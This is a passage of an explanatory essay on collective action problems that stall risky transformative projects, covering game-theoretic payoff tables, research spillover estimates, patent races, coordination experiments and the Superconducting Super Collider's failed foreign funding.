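# Why Risky Transformative Technologies Can Stall: Collective Action Problems in Investment, AI Development and AI Safety

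## What it takes to begin a large, risky project

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party acts in its own interest and the result is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. The standard examples are overgrazed pastures and polluted lakes, where people do too much of something. Collective action problems can also stop people from starting something. A new kind of power plant or vaccine may be worth far more to society than it costs, yet get no funding from any company or government, because the funder would bear the full cost and the risk of failure while most of the benefit would go to others.

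A hypothetical project costs $90 million and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it is worth $300 million, with $100 million going to each of three firms, no matter which of them paid. If it fails, the whole $90 million is lost.

On average, the three firms together would gain 0.5 × 300 − 90 = 60. A firm that paid for the project alone would average 0.5 × 100 − 90 = −40, gaining only 10 if the project succeeded and losing 90 if it failed. So no firm pays alone, and the project never starts unless the three find a way to share the cost. If they split it equally, each would put in 30 and gain 20 on average.

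The odds matter here as much as the sharing. Call the chance of success *p*. The three firms together come out ahead on average when 300*p* is more than 90, which means *p* above 0.3. A lone firm needs 100*p* to be more than 90, which means *p* above 0.9. Anywhere between those two figures the project is worth doing and no single firm will do it. A project certain to work would find a backer, since the lone firm would clear 10, and so would a coin-flip project whose backer kept the whole 300. (Gains that go to parties who did not pay are spillovers, the subject of "When the investor keeps only part of the gain".)

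### One project, two games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. A few of its terms help describe the firms' position. A *payoff* is what a player gets from a combination of choices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An outcome is *efficient* if no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off, and a Nash equilibrium may not be efficient.

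Suppose one of the three firms has pledged its 30 on condition that the other two, A and B, provide the remaining 60. A and B decide separately, without a contract, whether to pay, and either could provide the whole 60 if the other didn't pay. The table below shows their payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

| | B pays | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 20, 20 | −10, 50 |
| **A holds back** | 50, −10 | 0, 0 |

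If B pays, A gets 20 by paying and 50 by holding back. If B holds back, A loses 10 by paying and nothing by holding back. Holding back is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so neither pays. This is the only equilibrium and the only inefficient outcome in the table. A firm that gets the 50 by letting the other pay is free riding.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. The game is defined by the order of its payoffs, which from highest to lowest are for exploiting a cooperator,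 mutual cooperation, mutual refusal and cooperating alone. In the table, these payoffs are 50, 20, 0 and −10.

In a variant with one technical difference, the unfinished work consists of two parts that cost 30 each. Only A can build one and only B can build the other, and neither part is worth anything alone.

| | B pays | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 20, 20 | −30, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, −30 | 0, 0 |

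Neither firm can free ride, because a project with one part missing yields nothing. A does best to pay if B pays and to hold back if B holds back. So the table has two equilibria, and both firms prefer the one in which they both pay. This is a stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while a hare runs past that any one of them could catch alone. If both firms hold back, the result is a coordination failure, which is a stable outcome that is worse for everyone than another stable outcome and that persists because no one gains by moving alone.

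Two firms can miss the better equilibrium without either being greedy or foolish, because paying is a gamble on what the other firm will do. If A thinks B will pay with probability *q*, A's expected gain from paying is 20*q* − 30(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 0.6. A firm that thinks the other is equally likely to pay or not should therefore stay out. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) gives a higher threshold using the usual textbook payoffs (4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, 0 for hunting stag alone). With those payoffs, a hunter needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the partner will hunt stag.

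The two games differ most clearly in whether a firm has reason to keep a promise to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, the firm does better by breaking its promise, and it gains most from doing so when the other firm believed it. In the stag hunt, a firm whose promise is believed does better by keeping it, because the other firm will now pay and breaking the promise would mean losing 20.

*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tested this on 162 people in Barcelona, most of them students, who played for small sums against randomly changing partners. In some sessions, one member of each pair first sent a written note announcing their intended move. In the stag hunts, senders who announced the cooperative move then made it 94 percent of the time (296 of 315). Both players cooperated in 86 percent of all rounds with notes, compared with 19 percent without. In a prisoner's dilemma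 with similar notes, senders announced cooperation almost 80 percent of the time, but then cooperated in roughly one in ten of those cases.

The game theorist Robert Aumann had pointed out that in some stag hunts, a player who means to play safe still gains if the other cooperates. Such a player will promise cooperation whatever he or she intends to do, so the listener should learn nothing from the promise. Charness's stag hunts were of this kind, but the notes still worked. When senders wrote their notes before choosing a move, mutual cooperation followed 90 percent of the cooperative notes. That fell to 46 percent when the receiver knew that the sender had chosen a move first. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players send messages at the same time and concluded that agreements in such games are fragile. By Charness's account, 81 percent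 of messages in their version announced cooperation, but only 42 percent of moves were cooperative. Aumann's objection doesn't apply to the second table above, because a firm that holds back gets 0 whatever the other does and has no motive to lure the other in. It would apply if A and B were rivals and A would be glad to see B waste 30.

The way to get a stalled project moving therefore depends on which game it resembles. Talk may be enough to start a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma needs something that changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable contract. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) similarly distinguishes coordination problems, where individual and group interests mostly agree, from competitive situations, where they diverge. He classes races between AI developers as competitive (see "Why AI developers may spend too little on safety").

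But a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt if the same players expect to meet again, because cheating now can lose them cooperation later. In an example from Skyrms, two players get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both refuse, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose each round has a 60 percent chance of being followed by another. Two players who cooperate until someone cheats can then expect a total of 5 each, while a cheat who meets such a player can expect only 4.5. Two players who always cheat still have no reason to change, so the repeated game is a stag hunt. This is somewhat reassuring for firms that do business together every year, but less helpful for a huge project that nobody expects to repeat.

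The number of players also matters. Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people could not. The section "When a project needs several backers at once" covers this difficulty.

### Losing money and doing harm

People call a project "risky" in two senses, and the two tend to push investment in opposite directions.

One obstacle is the backer's risk of losing money. The calculations above assumed that firms care only about average returns, but real backers often stay out for fear of a loss. A firm that joins the three-way split has an equal chance of gaining 70 or losing 30. If losing 30 would bankrupt it, it may stay out despite the average gain of 20. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that society should take on a risky project whenever its expected return beats the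 market rate, however widely the results may vary. But backers cannot pass enough of the risk on to others. Insurance against a failed invention would weaken the inventor's incentive to succeed. Selling shares spreads the loss, but the managers then no longer receive the full reward for their decisions. Arrow therefore expected too little investment in risky activities, especially research.

That is only a tendency. Arrow allowed that a taste for risk could produce the opposite error, though he thought limited funds made it less likely. Hirshleifer (1971) described an incentive for too much private research, because someone who learns something before everyone else can profit by shifting wealth from other people without adding to the total.

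The other risk is harm to people who never agreed to bear it. If the three-firm project also carries a one-in-ten chance of an accident that costs outsiders 800, the expected harm is 80. Firms that do not have to pay for accidents still expect to gain 60 between them, so they will go ahead if they can organize the project, even though society as a whole has an expected loss of 20. In this case, the danger is that firms invest too much or too fast.

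*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast industries should adopt a new technology. The technology raises growth in every industry that adopts it, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries will then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people can reasonably become more confident that none is coming, so the best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Firms that bear only part of the damage can adopt too fast. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, adoption should generally be slower for a technology that promises faster growth.

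Their model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. This assumption favors waiting, since some dangers come to light only in use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both with and without use, and still finds value in holding back when an expansion cannot be undone, because a smaller scale now keeps open the option of stopping later. A firm that does not bear all of the harm, or that captures an outsized share of the gains, gives that option too little weight.

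The same project can carry both risks, in which case the errors may partly cancel out. If the accident is counted, the three firms' failure to coordinate hurts them but benefits everyone else. Whether a stall is a loss therefore depends on whose gains and losses are counted.

### What "transformative" means here

Most writers on AI use "transformative" to describe enormous changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collect four earlier definitions, two of which require change on the scale of the industrial revolution. They propose a looser definition based on "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could reverse even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies, since removing it now would probably kill people on a catastrophic scale. Nuclear weapons also qualify, because they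 permanently altered the relations between great powers despite having few economic uses.

A transformative project is hard to fund, first of all, because it is too large for most backers to treat as one small bet among many, which is how big companies usually absorb failed research. Backers also cannot recover their money from a half-built plant, and some of the harms cannot be undone. The benefits are wide but hard to foresee, so no one can ask the eventual beneficiaries to contribute beforehand. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives examples of how far uses can drift from intentions, including military research that led to nuclear power and drones that were first meant to improve daily life but were later used in war.

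### When a stall is a collective action problem

Many projects find no backers because they are bad projects. If the chance of success in the three-firm example were one quarter instead of one half, the project would be worth 75 on average and cost 90, and all three firms would be right to refuse. To an outsider, this case can look identical to the original one, because both have hopeful engineers, a cost estimate and three firms that refuse. Seeing how a project turned out doesn't settle whether it was a good bet either, because the result depends partly on luck.

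Before a stall counts as a collective action problem, then, someone has to show that:

1. The project was worth doing on what people could know at the time, after counting the best other use of the money and the expected harm to outsiders.
2. Some division of the costs and gains would have left every party better off than the stall did. If one party would lose from the project and nobody could afford to compensate it, the parties have a plain conflict of interest.
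3. The parties held back because of how the costs and gains fell among them, or because of what they expected the others to do. A firm that doubts the engineering, or cannot get a permit, has a different problem.
4. Some real arrangement could have done better, once its own costs are in the sum.

Because motives are hard to observe, it helps to imagine that the three firms merge while the technology stays the same. The merged firm pays the whole 90 and keeps the whole 300, so it builds the project if the odds of success are one half and drops it if they are one quarter. If a single owner of all the gains would still reject the project, the division between the firms was not what stopped it. A large subsidy is a much poorer test, because firms will start almost any project if they receive enough public money.

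The requirement of a *real* arrangement comes from the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 attacked what he called the "nirvana approach" to policy. His main target, as Essential Scholars (2023) recounts, was Arrow's paper on invention. Demsetz objected that showing how a market falls short of an ideal does not show that any available alternative would do better. He preferred to compare actual institutions and pick the one likely to come closest to the ideal, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). The objection does not refute Arrow's account of why backers hold back, but it raises the standard for calling the result a failure. If getting the three firms to share a bill of 90 would cost 70 in legal fees, monitoring and delay, that cost would exceed the expected gain of 60.

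## When the investor keeps only part of the gain

In the three-firm example, a firm that pays for the whole project collects only a third of what the project yields. Write *s* for the investor's share of the gain, *E* for the expected gain to everyone together, and *C* for the cost. Investing alone pays, on average, when

*s* × *E* ≥ *C*.

Here *E* is 150 and *C* is 90, so a lone firm would have to keep 60 percent of the gain to cover its cost. It keeps 33 percent, which is worth 50. The firm would build the project if a patent raised its share to 60 percent or a cheaper design cut the cost to 50.

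An investor who keeps only a tenth of the gain will still go ahead with a project if the whole gain is at least ten times the cost.

### Why the gains from research leak

The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained why investors in research tend to keep only a small share of the gain, Nelson in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Arrow in 1962.

Their argument starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same knowledge at almost no extra cost. A factory that learns a better way to make steel can use it for one ton or a million, and a second factory can use it without taking it from the first. Arrow reasoned that once the knowledge exists, everyone should have it for the cost of passing it on. But at that price the inventor can't recover the cost of the research, and any higher price keeps out some people who would have benefited.

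The inventor also can't fully stop other people from using the information. Anyone who buys it can copy and resell it. Using it reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Selling it is hard too, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents give only partial protection. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. To capture the full value of that finding, a patent holder would have to charge everyone who relied on that property, every researcher who then thought of testing related metals, and everyone who benefited from what those researchers found.

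The remaining premise, covered in "What it takes to begin a large, risky project", is that inventors cannot fully insure themselves against failure.

Both men expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results mostly feed into other research. Nelson gave the example of Louis Pasteur, who was studying cholera in chickens when he accidentally gave some of them a weakened culture. They fell ill and recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, so he investigated why. A poultry company might have paid for a cure for chicken cholera, but it could hardly have profited from everything that vaccination led to. Nelson thought companies with a wide range of products were the most likely to pay for basic research, because they had the best chance of finding a use for an unexpected result.

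Even a patent that works perfectly doesn't let the investor keep all of the gain. Arrow showed this for inventions that cut production costs. For example, suppose that customers buy 100 − *p* units of a product at price *p*, and that competing manufacturers can make it for 60 a unit.

- A modest invention lowers the cost to 50. The inventor can charge a royalty of 10 a unit, since manufacturers would go back to the old method if it were any higher. The price stays at 60, buyers take 40 units, and the inventor earns 400. Free use of the invention would have been worth 450, so the inventor gets 89 percent of the possible gain.
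- A radical invention lowers the cost to zero. The most profitable royalty is 50, at which buyers take 50 units and the inventor earns 2,500. Free use would have been worth 4,200, so the inventor gets 60 percent.

If the radical invention cost 3,000 to develop, no private inventor would develop it. Arrow tentatively suggested that markets are biased against major inventions for this reason. He also showed that a monopolist has less reason to invent than an outsider who sells to a competitive industry. In the example, a monopolist using the old method already earns 400, so the radical invention would add only 2,100 to its profits. This is a reason to doubt Nelson's hopes for large companies, though a company can sell many products without having a monopoly in any of them.

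Nelson later admitted, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), that he had wrongly assumed nobody could patent the findings of basic science. American courts had allowed patents on purified proteins and isolated genes, for example. He still thought such patents a bad idea because, although they raise the investor's share, they let one patent holder decide who may work on the next step, and fields advance fastest when many people try competing approaches. He also thought that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly. Inventors often fail to imagine the path that research ends up taking, let alone put a probability on it. For a truly new technology, then, *E* in the condition above may be little more than a guess.

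Joint development doesn't remove the problem either. Curello (2024), in *Incentives for Collective Innovation*, models partners who improve a technology while using it and cannot see how hard the others work. Each improvement makes the technology more profitable for all of them to use, yet they stop improving it no later than a lone developer would. A small improvement can even leave every partner worse off, because the higher profit from use leads them all to cut back sharply on further improvement.

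### How large the gap is

A company's research can help other companies by teaching them something useful, but it can also hurt them by taking away their customers, which makes spillovers hard to measure. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates these effects by comparing companies on both the technologies they patent and the markets they sell in. For example, a maker of medical scanners and a maker of airport scanners may use similar technology but share no customers. If one does better when the other spends more on research, it probably learned from that research.

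For each of 705 listed American companies, the economists added up the research spending of all the other companies in two ways, one giving more weight to companies with similar patents and the other to companies selling in the same markets. They then tested how the two totals were related to the company's market value, patents, productivity and own research. Companies in a promising field may all spend more and do better without helping each other, so the economists used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which alter research spending for reasons that have little to do with how promising a field is. They found that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

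Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 companies. Their calculation of the yearly return on an extra dollar of research is short enough to show:

- Private return: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 percent
- Social return: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent

The 2.345 is the median company's sales divided by its accumulated research spending. A company's output rises by 0.015 percent when its own accumulated research rises by 1 percent, and by 0.231 percent when the research of technologically similar companies rises by the same proportion. The 0.043 stands for business taken from rivals. It is half of the 0.086 percent by which a company's market value falls when its rivals' research rises by 1 percent, because the economists assume that half of this loss comes from lower output and half from lower prices.

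So the social return is about four times the private one. The finding that the social return is larger is more reliable than the exact ratio, because the calculation treats all companies as equal in size and equally connected. The tax-break test cut the estimated effect of other companies' knowledge on market value by two-thirds, which suggests that some of the original effect came from whole fields rising together. But it slightly increased the estimated effect on productivity, which drives the social return.

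These figures apply to one more dollar of ordinary research at listed companies that hold patents. A single enormous project could have a much higher or lower return. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, found that knowledge spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, with a temporary rise around the dot-com boom.

The social return can also be estimated for the whole economy. Under some simplifying assumptions, it equals the yearly growth from new ideas divided by the share of output spent on research. If ideas add 1 percent a year to output and research takes up 2.5 percent of it, an extra dollar of research returns 40 cents a year. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers used economy-wide reasoning in 2020 to estimate the average return on innovation, and also found it very high. Such estimates depend on how much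 growth one credits to paid research rather than to other things, such as experience on the job.

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States keep about 2 percent of the gains from their innovations, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. If that share applied to every project, an innovation would have to be worth 50 times its cost before anyone would pay for it. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *R&D is a huge externality so why do markets do so much*, points out how odd this looks beside actual spending, which it puts at $463 billion a year for the private sector and $138 billion for the public sector. But Nordhaus's figure is an average across the economy. Companies choose projects on which they expect to keep enough to cover their costs, and a few hugely valuable innovations can lower the average share and still be profitable. A low average share is therefore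 compatible with a great deal of private research, though it doesn't show how many worthwhile projects went unfunded.

### Stolen business and patent races

Competition can also make companies do too much research. Suppose a company spends 10 on a slightly better product, takes 15 in profit from a rival, and makes customers better off by 2. The company gains 5, but society loses 8 because the 15 only moves from one company to another. Hirshleifer made a similar point about private research that only shifts wealth.

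A patent race adds duplication. Suppose that an invention is worth 200 to society, and that any team can spend 30 for an independent 50% chance of finding it. If several succeed, each is equally likely to get the patent. A first team adds 100 to society's expected gain and a second adds 50, but a third would add only 25, less than its cost. Two teams are best. The number that actually enter depends on how much of the 200 the winner keeps:

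| Winner keeps | Teams that enter | Society's expected gain, after research costs |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6 | 17 |
| Half | 2 | 90 |
| A third | 1 | 70 |

When the winner keeps the whole gain, a sixth team still expects to earn slightly more than it spends, although most of what it wins would otherwise have gone to the other five. When the winner keeps only a third of the gain, the second team stays out even though society would benefit from its attempt. The same race can therefore attract too much research or too little, depending on the winner's share. Some duplication is useful, however. Arrow favored trying many approaches early, when nobody knows which will work, and dropping the weaker ones as results come in.

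In the data on American companies, knowledge spillovers are clearly larger than business stealing. Business stealing accounts for 0.043 of the 0.058 in the private-return calculation, so about three-quarters of a company's reward for research comes at its rivals' expense. Without it, the private return would be about 3.5 percent. Even so, the knowledge spillover would have to be less than a fifth of its estimated size before the private return exceeded the social one. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) had also considered theoretical objections to public support for research and concluded that the evidence still pointed to too little research without that support.

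The balance varies by industry. Of the high-technology industries that Bloom and colleagues compared, pharmaceuticals had the most business stealing, more than computer hardware or medical devices. Lucking and colleagues suggest that the reason is "me-too" drugs, which closely resemble drugs already on the market. Small companies also produce lower social returns than large ones, because they tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use what they learn. So an argument for more research in general is a weak argument for any particular project, especially one that would give customers much the same thing as an existing product or that several well-funded teams are already pursuing.

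### What a government can carry

A national government collects a much larger share of the gain than a company does, because most of the customers, imitators and later inventors who benefit at home are its citizens. It can also bear more risk. Arrow and Robert Lind gave the classic argument in 1970. If 100 million taxpayers fund the $90 million project and share its gains, each will either lose 90 cents or come out $2.10 ahead. Hardly anyone would pay to avoid such a small bet, so the government can judge the project almost entirely on its average return.

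A cautious person will pay roughly *kv* to avoid a gamble with variance *v* (a measure of how widely the results spread), where *k* reflects how much that person dislikes risk. If *n* similar people split the gamble equally, each faces a variance of *v*/*n*² and would pay only *kv*/*n*² to avoid it. Together they would pay *kv*/*n*, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

This works only if the project's result is unrelated to the taxpayers' other income. If it would fail in years when everyone is already poorer, people will mind the loss more, and adding taxpayers won't remove that part of the risk. The theorem also applies only to losses that people can divide. If a plant poisons a town's water, spreading the construction bill across the country doesn't help the town. If an accident would endanger everyone, each additional person is one more person at risk. So a government's ability to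 absorb a financial loss doesn't justify worrying less about the risk of harm.

Like insurance, public funding can also weaken the incentive to succeed. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, the RAND economist Charles Hitch described how the Army Air Corps bought aircraft before the Second World War. Companies built prototypes with their own money, and the losers of a flying competition lost their stake. By the early 1960s a new aircraft or missile could cost $500 million to $2 billion to develop, too much for any company to risk, so the Air Force chose a winner from drawings and paid its costs. Companies responded with optimistic promises, and the winner no longer had a competitor. Arrow also reported Hitch's view that governments tend to avoid risky inventions, even though they can afford them. (The section "Contracts and public money that get stalled projects started" looks at ways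 to pay for results instead.)

The return on public research is hard to measure because governments may spend more on it when the economy is already doing well. To avoid this problem, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, whose work the National Science Board's *Winning Race for Future* cites, studied changes in how much money Congress set aside for research. They found that nondefense research led to substantial gains in productivity, though these took years to appear.

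But a government has little reason to count gains that go abroad. A country that would get a quarter of the benefit from a research program is in much the same position as a firm that would get a quarter of the profit. Suppose the program has five stages, each costing $10 billion, with the most valuable work first:

| Stage | Gain to the world ($ billion) | Gain to a country with a 25% share ($ billion) |
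|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 |

The first four stages are worth their cost to the world, but the country acting alone will stop after two. The two stages it skips would have cost $20 billion and been worth $40 billion to the world. Its program may still look generous and successful from outside, because the two stages it funded cost $20 billion and returned $150 billion. A country with a 5 percent share would gain only $5 billion from the first stage, so it would fund nothing, but it receives $7.5 billion for free once the larger country has paid for two stages. Research that protects people everywhere, possibly including some work on AI safety, is especially likely to be underfunded in this way.

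If other countries contributed $3.75 billion to the third stage, the large country would pay the remaining $6.25 billion. The other countries would together gain $18.75 billion. But if there are a hundred of them, each would prefer that the other ninety-nine pay.

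## When a project needs several backers at once

A threshold project produces nothing unless contributions reach a fixed minimum. Half a bridge carries no traffic, however much its backers have spent. The three-firm project becomes one if each firm has to pay 30, none can cover for another, and nobody gets any money back if the total falls short. Each firm then gains 20 on average if all three pay, but loses 30 if it pays and either of the others doesn't. (Refund rules change this a great deal, as "Contracts and public money that get stalled projects started" explains.)

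As in the two-firm stag hunt, each firm's cost is 30 and the finished project is worth 50 to it, so it should pay only if it is at least 60 percent sure (30/50) that everyone else will. Each firm now has two partners. If each partner pays with probability *q*, independently of the other, both pay with probability *q*², so *q* must be at least √0.6, or about 77 percent. If ten firms face the same individual costs and gains, each depends on nine others, so *q*⁹ must be at least 0.6 and *q* at least about 94 percent. A firm that is 90 percent sure of each of its nine partners should still refuse, because the chance that all nine pay is only 39 percent.

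More generally, suppose there are *n* firms, and each pays *c* toward a project worth *v* to it on average. A firm should pay only if

*q* ≥ (*c*/*v*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The table shows the result when *v* is 50, as in the example, and each firm's share of the cost is either 30 or 40.

| Number of firms | Confidence needed in each partner if the share is 30 | If the share is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
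| 3 | 77% | 89% |
| 10 | 94% | 98% |
| 50 | 99% | more than 99% |

Rising costs and missing partners are therefore hard to tell apart. When each firm's share of the cost rises from 30 to 40, the project is still worth doing, but a firm that was 80 percent sure of each of its two partners now has reason to leave and to expect that they will leave too. Once the share passes 50, the project costs too much even for a firm that is certain its partners will stay.

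The formula overstates the difficulty when backers tend to make the same decision. If all the other firms follow the same adviser, so that either all of them pay or none do, a firm needs only 60 percent confidence that they will pay, no matter how many there are.

### When two payers are enough

If one rule changes so that two payments of 45 are enough to build the project, the two firms that pay each gain 5 on average, and the third gains 50 without paying. Neither payer wants to pull out, because the project would collapse and it would get nothing. The third firm doesn't want to pay either, because that would cut its gain from 50 to 5. It is therefore stable for exactly two firms to pay. It is also stable for no one to pay, since a firm that paid alone would lose 45. All three firms prefer having any two of them pay to having no project, but each wants the other two to pay.

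A project can still stall when it needs only two of three possible backers. A firm's payment makes a difference only if exactly one of the others pays. If both pay, the project doesn't need a third payment, and if neither does, the money is lost. The firm should pay only if it is at least 90 percent sure that exactly one other firm will, because the payment of 45 is 90 percent of the 50 it would gain from the project. If it thinks the other two are equally likely to pay and decide independently, the chance that exactly one pays is at most 50 percent. So no firm pays unless something singles out two of them, such as an agreement or a widely shared expectation about whose job it is.

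### The best outcome and the safer choice

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two standards for predicting which equilibrium players will reach. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if every player does at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium, and at least one player does better. When all three firms must pay, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one in which they all pay.

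*Risk dominance* takes into account how much a player could lose if the others act differently. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where both players make the choice that does better on average against a partner equally likely to make either choice. In the two-firm stag hunt, a firm facing such a partner loses 5 on average by paying and nothing by holding back, so holding back is risk-dominant even though paying is payoff-dominant. If each firm's share fell from 30 to 20, a firm would gain 5 on average by paying, and paying would be both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant.

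Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in 1988, arguing that rational players would choose the outcome they all preferred. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and favored risk dominance.

### What groups do in the laboratory

The best-known experiment on this question is by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an "effort" from 1 to 7, without talking. A student's pay in dollars for each round was

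0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got only 10 cents. Any effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and all the students earned the most when everyone chose 7.

The groups ended up near the worst equilibrium. First choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72 percent of the students were choosing an effort of 1. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 percent immediately chose 7, and 96 percent did by the fifth round, which suggests that the students had understood the game. But when effort cost money again, 84 percent dropped to 1 within five rounds, so their success had not given them lasting confidence in one another.

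Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. Among students who kept the same partner, 90 percent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, but choices showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

The confidence formula helps explain the difference. For a student choosing between 1 and 7, high effort gains 60 cents if everyone else also chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. For high effort to be worthwhile, a single partner has to be at least 50 percent likely to choose 7, but in a group of 16, each of the other fifteen has to be about 95 percent likely to do so. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) adds an account of how the students learned. In a large group, the best equilibrium breaks down after a single low choice, because low effort then becomes the better choice for everyone else. When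 people are paired at random, high effort can remain the better choice while low effort is fairly rare.

In a later experiment by the same team, pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, so a few low choices could not spoil the result. Groups of nine stayed at the median of their first round, whatever it was. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, point out that this version also changed the penalties for missing the target, so it isn't a clean test of the median rule.

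Their survey confirms that other experimenters reproduced the collapse, in groups as small as six. But it also covers many ways to prevent it:

- Free messages as simple as "I intend to play" followed by a number helped groups reach the best equilibrium quickly.
- Charging people to take part solved the problem completely in two studies. People tend to avoid choices that are sure to leave them with a loss, so a player who has paid to enter has a reason to aim high, and the others know this.
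- Groups that started small and added members slowly could stay at high effort, provided that the newcomers knew the group's record.
- Raising the payoff from the best equilibrium, or lowering the cost of effort, also led to more success.

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Their laboratory evidence is good. For real life, they mainly argue that the conditions that help groups coordinate, such as talking and watching what others do, are more realistic than those in the original experiments. But they also note that experimenters had hardly tried to match their games to real situations. Backers of a reactor can talk as much as they like, but they can't start with a tenth of a reactor and add members slowly, or build it ten times to learn what the other backers will do. They also have to guess what the project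 is worth, while students in the experiments could look up their payoffs in a table.

In experiments on *threshold public goods*, members of a group decide how much to give toward something they will all enjoy if the total is high enough. Crawford considers the results of Mark Isaac and colleagues' 1989 threshold experiments similar to those of the large minimum-effort groups. In 2000, Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks pooled earlier threshold experiments and found that people gave more when the good was worth more relative to its cost. This fits the formula, in which a higher *v* or a lower *c* reduces the confidence each backer needs.

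Alphons van de Kragt, John Orbell and Robyn Dawes tested groups in which only some members had to pay. They gave each of seven strangers $5 and promised everyone $10 if enough of them gave up their $5. Groups that could talk beforehand typically agreed on exactly who would pay, and those people then paid. Each payer knew the bonus depended on his or her own $5, much as each of the two paying firms knows the project would fail without it. Agreeing on who pays can therefore be enough, though a firm asked to accept 5 while a rival gets 50 may argue longer than a student with $5 at stake.

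### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, a 54-mile underground ring in Texas. Congress canceled it in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas spent about $2 billion.

The plan for the Superconducting Super Collider depended on contributions from other countries. According to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the Department of Energy estimated in 1991 that the collider would cost $8.25 billion and hoped to get $1.7 billion of this from abroad. By September 1992 it had about $15 million, in labor and materials from India, Russia and China. Most of that was a discount that the department counted as a contribution, because it paid Russian and Chinese laboratories about half of what the same work would have cost in the United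 States.

Japan would have to contribute more than $1 billion. Japanese officials told the auditors that they would need to see strong support from both the president and Congress before contributing, but many members of Congress wanted to see foreign money first. Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) recounts that in 1990 the House passed a bill that would have capped federal spending on the collider at $5 billion and required other countries to cover 20 percent of the cost. Japan and Congress were in something like a stag hunt, with each unwilling to commit without the other.

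The White House had a chance to break the deadlock in early 1993, when the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter for President Clinton to send to Japan's prime minister, asking for $1 billion. Clinton never sent it. In *A bridge too far*, Riordan (2016) found memos in which Clinton's advisers recommended against the letter, partly because Japan might conclude that the United States cared more about the collider than about aid to Russia.

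Even a firmer American commitment might not have been enough. Western European governments had already committed most of their physics money to CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, which was considering its own large collider. The Reagan administration had promoted the American machine as a way to restore the country's lead in physics, which Riordan argues left other nations with the unattractive role of junior partner. They also expected access to the collider once it existed, so they had some reason to free ride by letting American taxpayers pay for it, and reassurance would not have removed that incentive.

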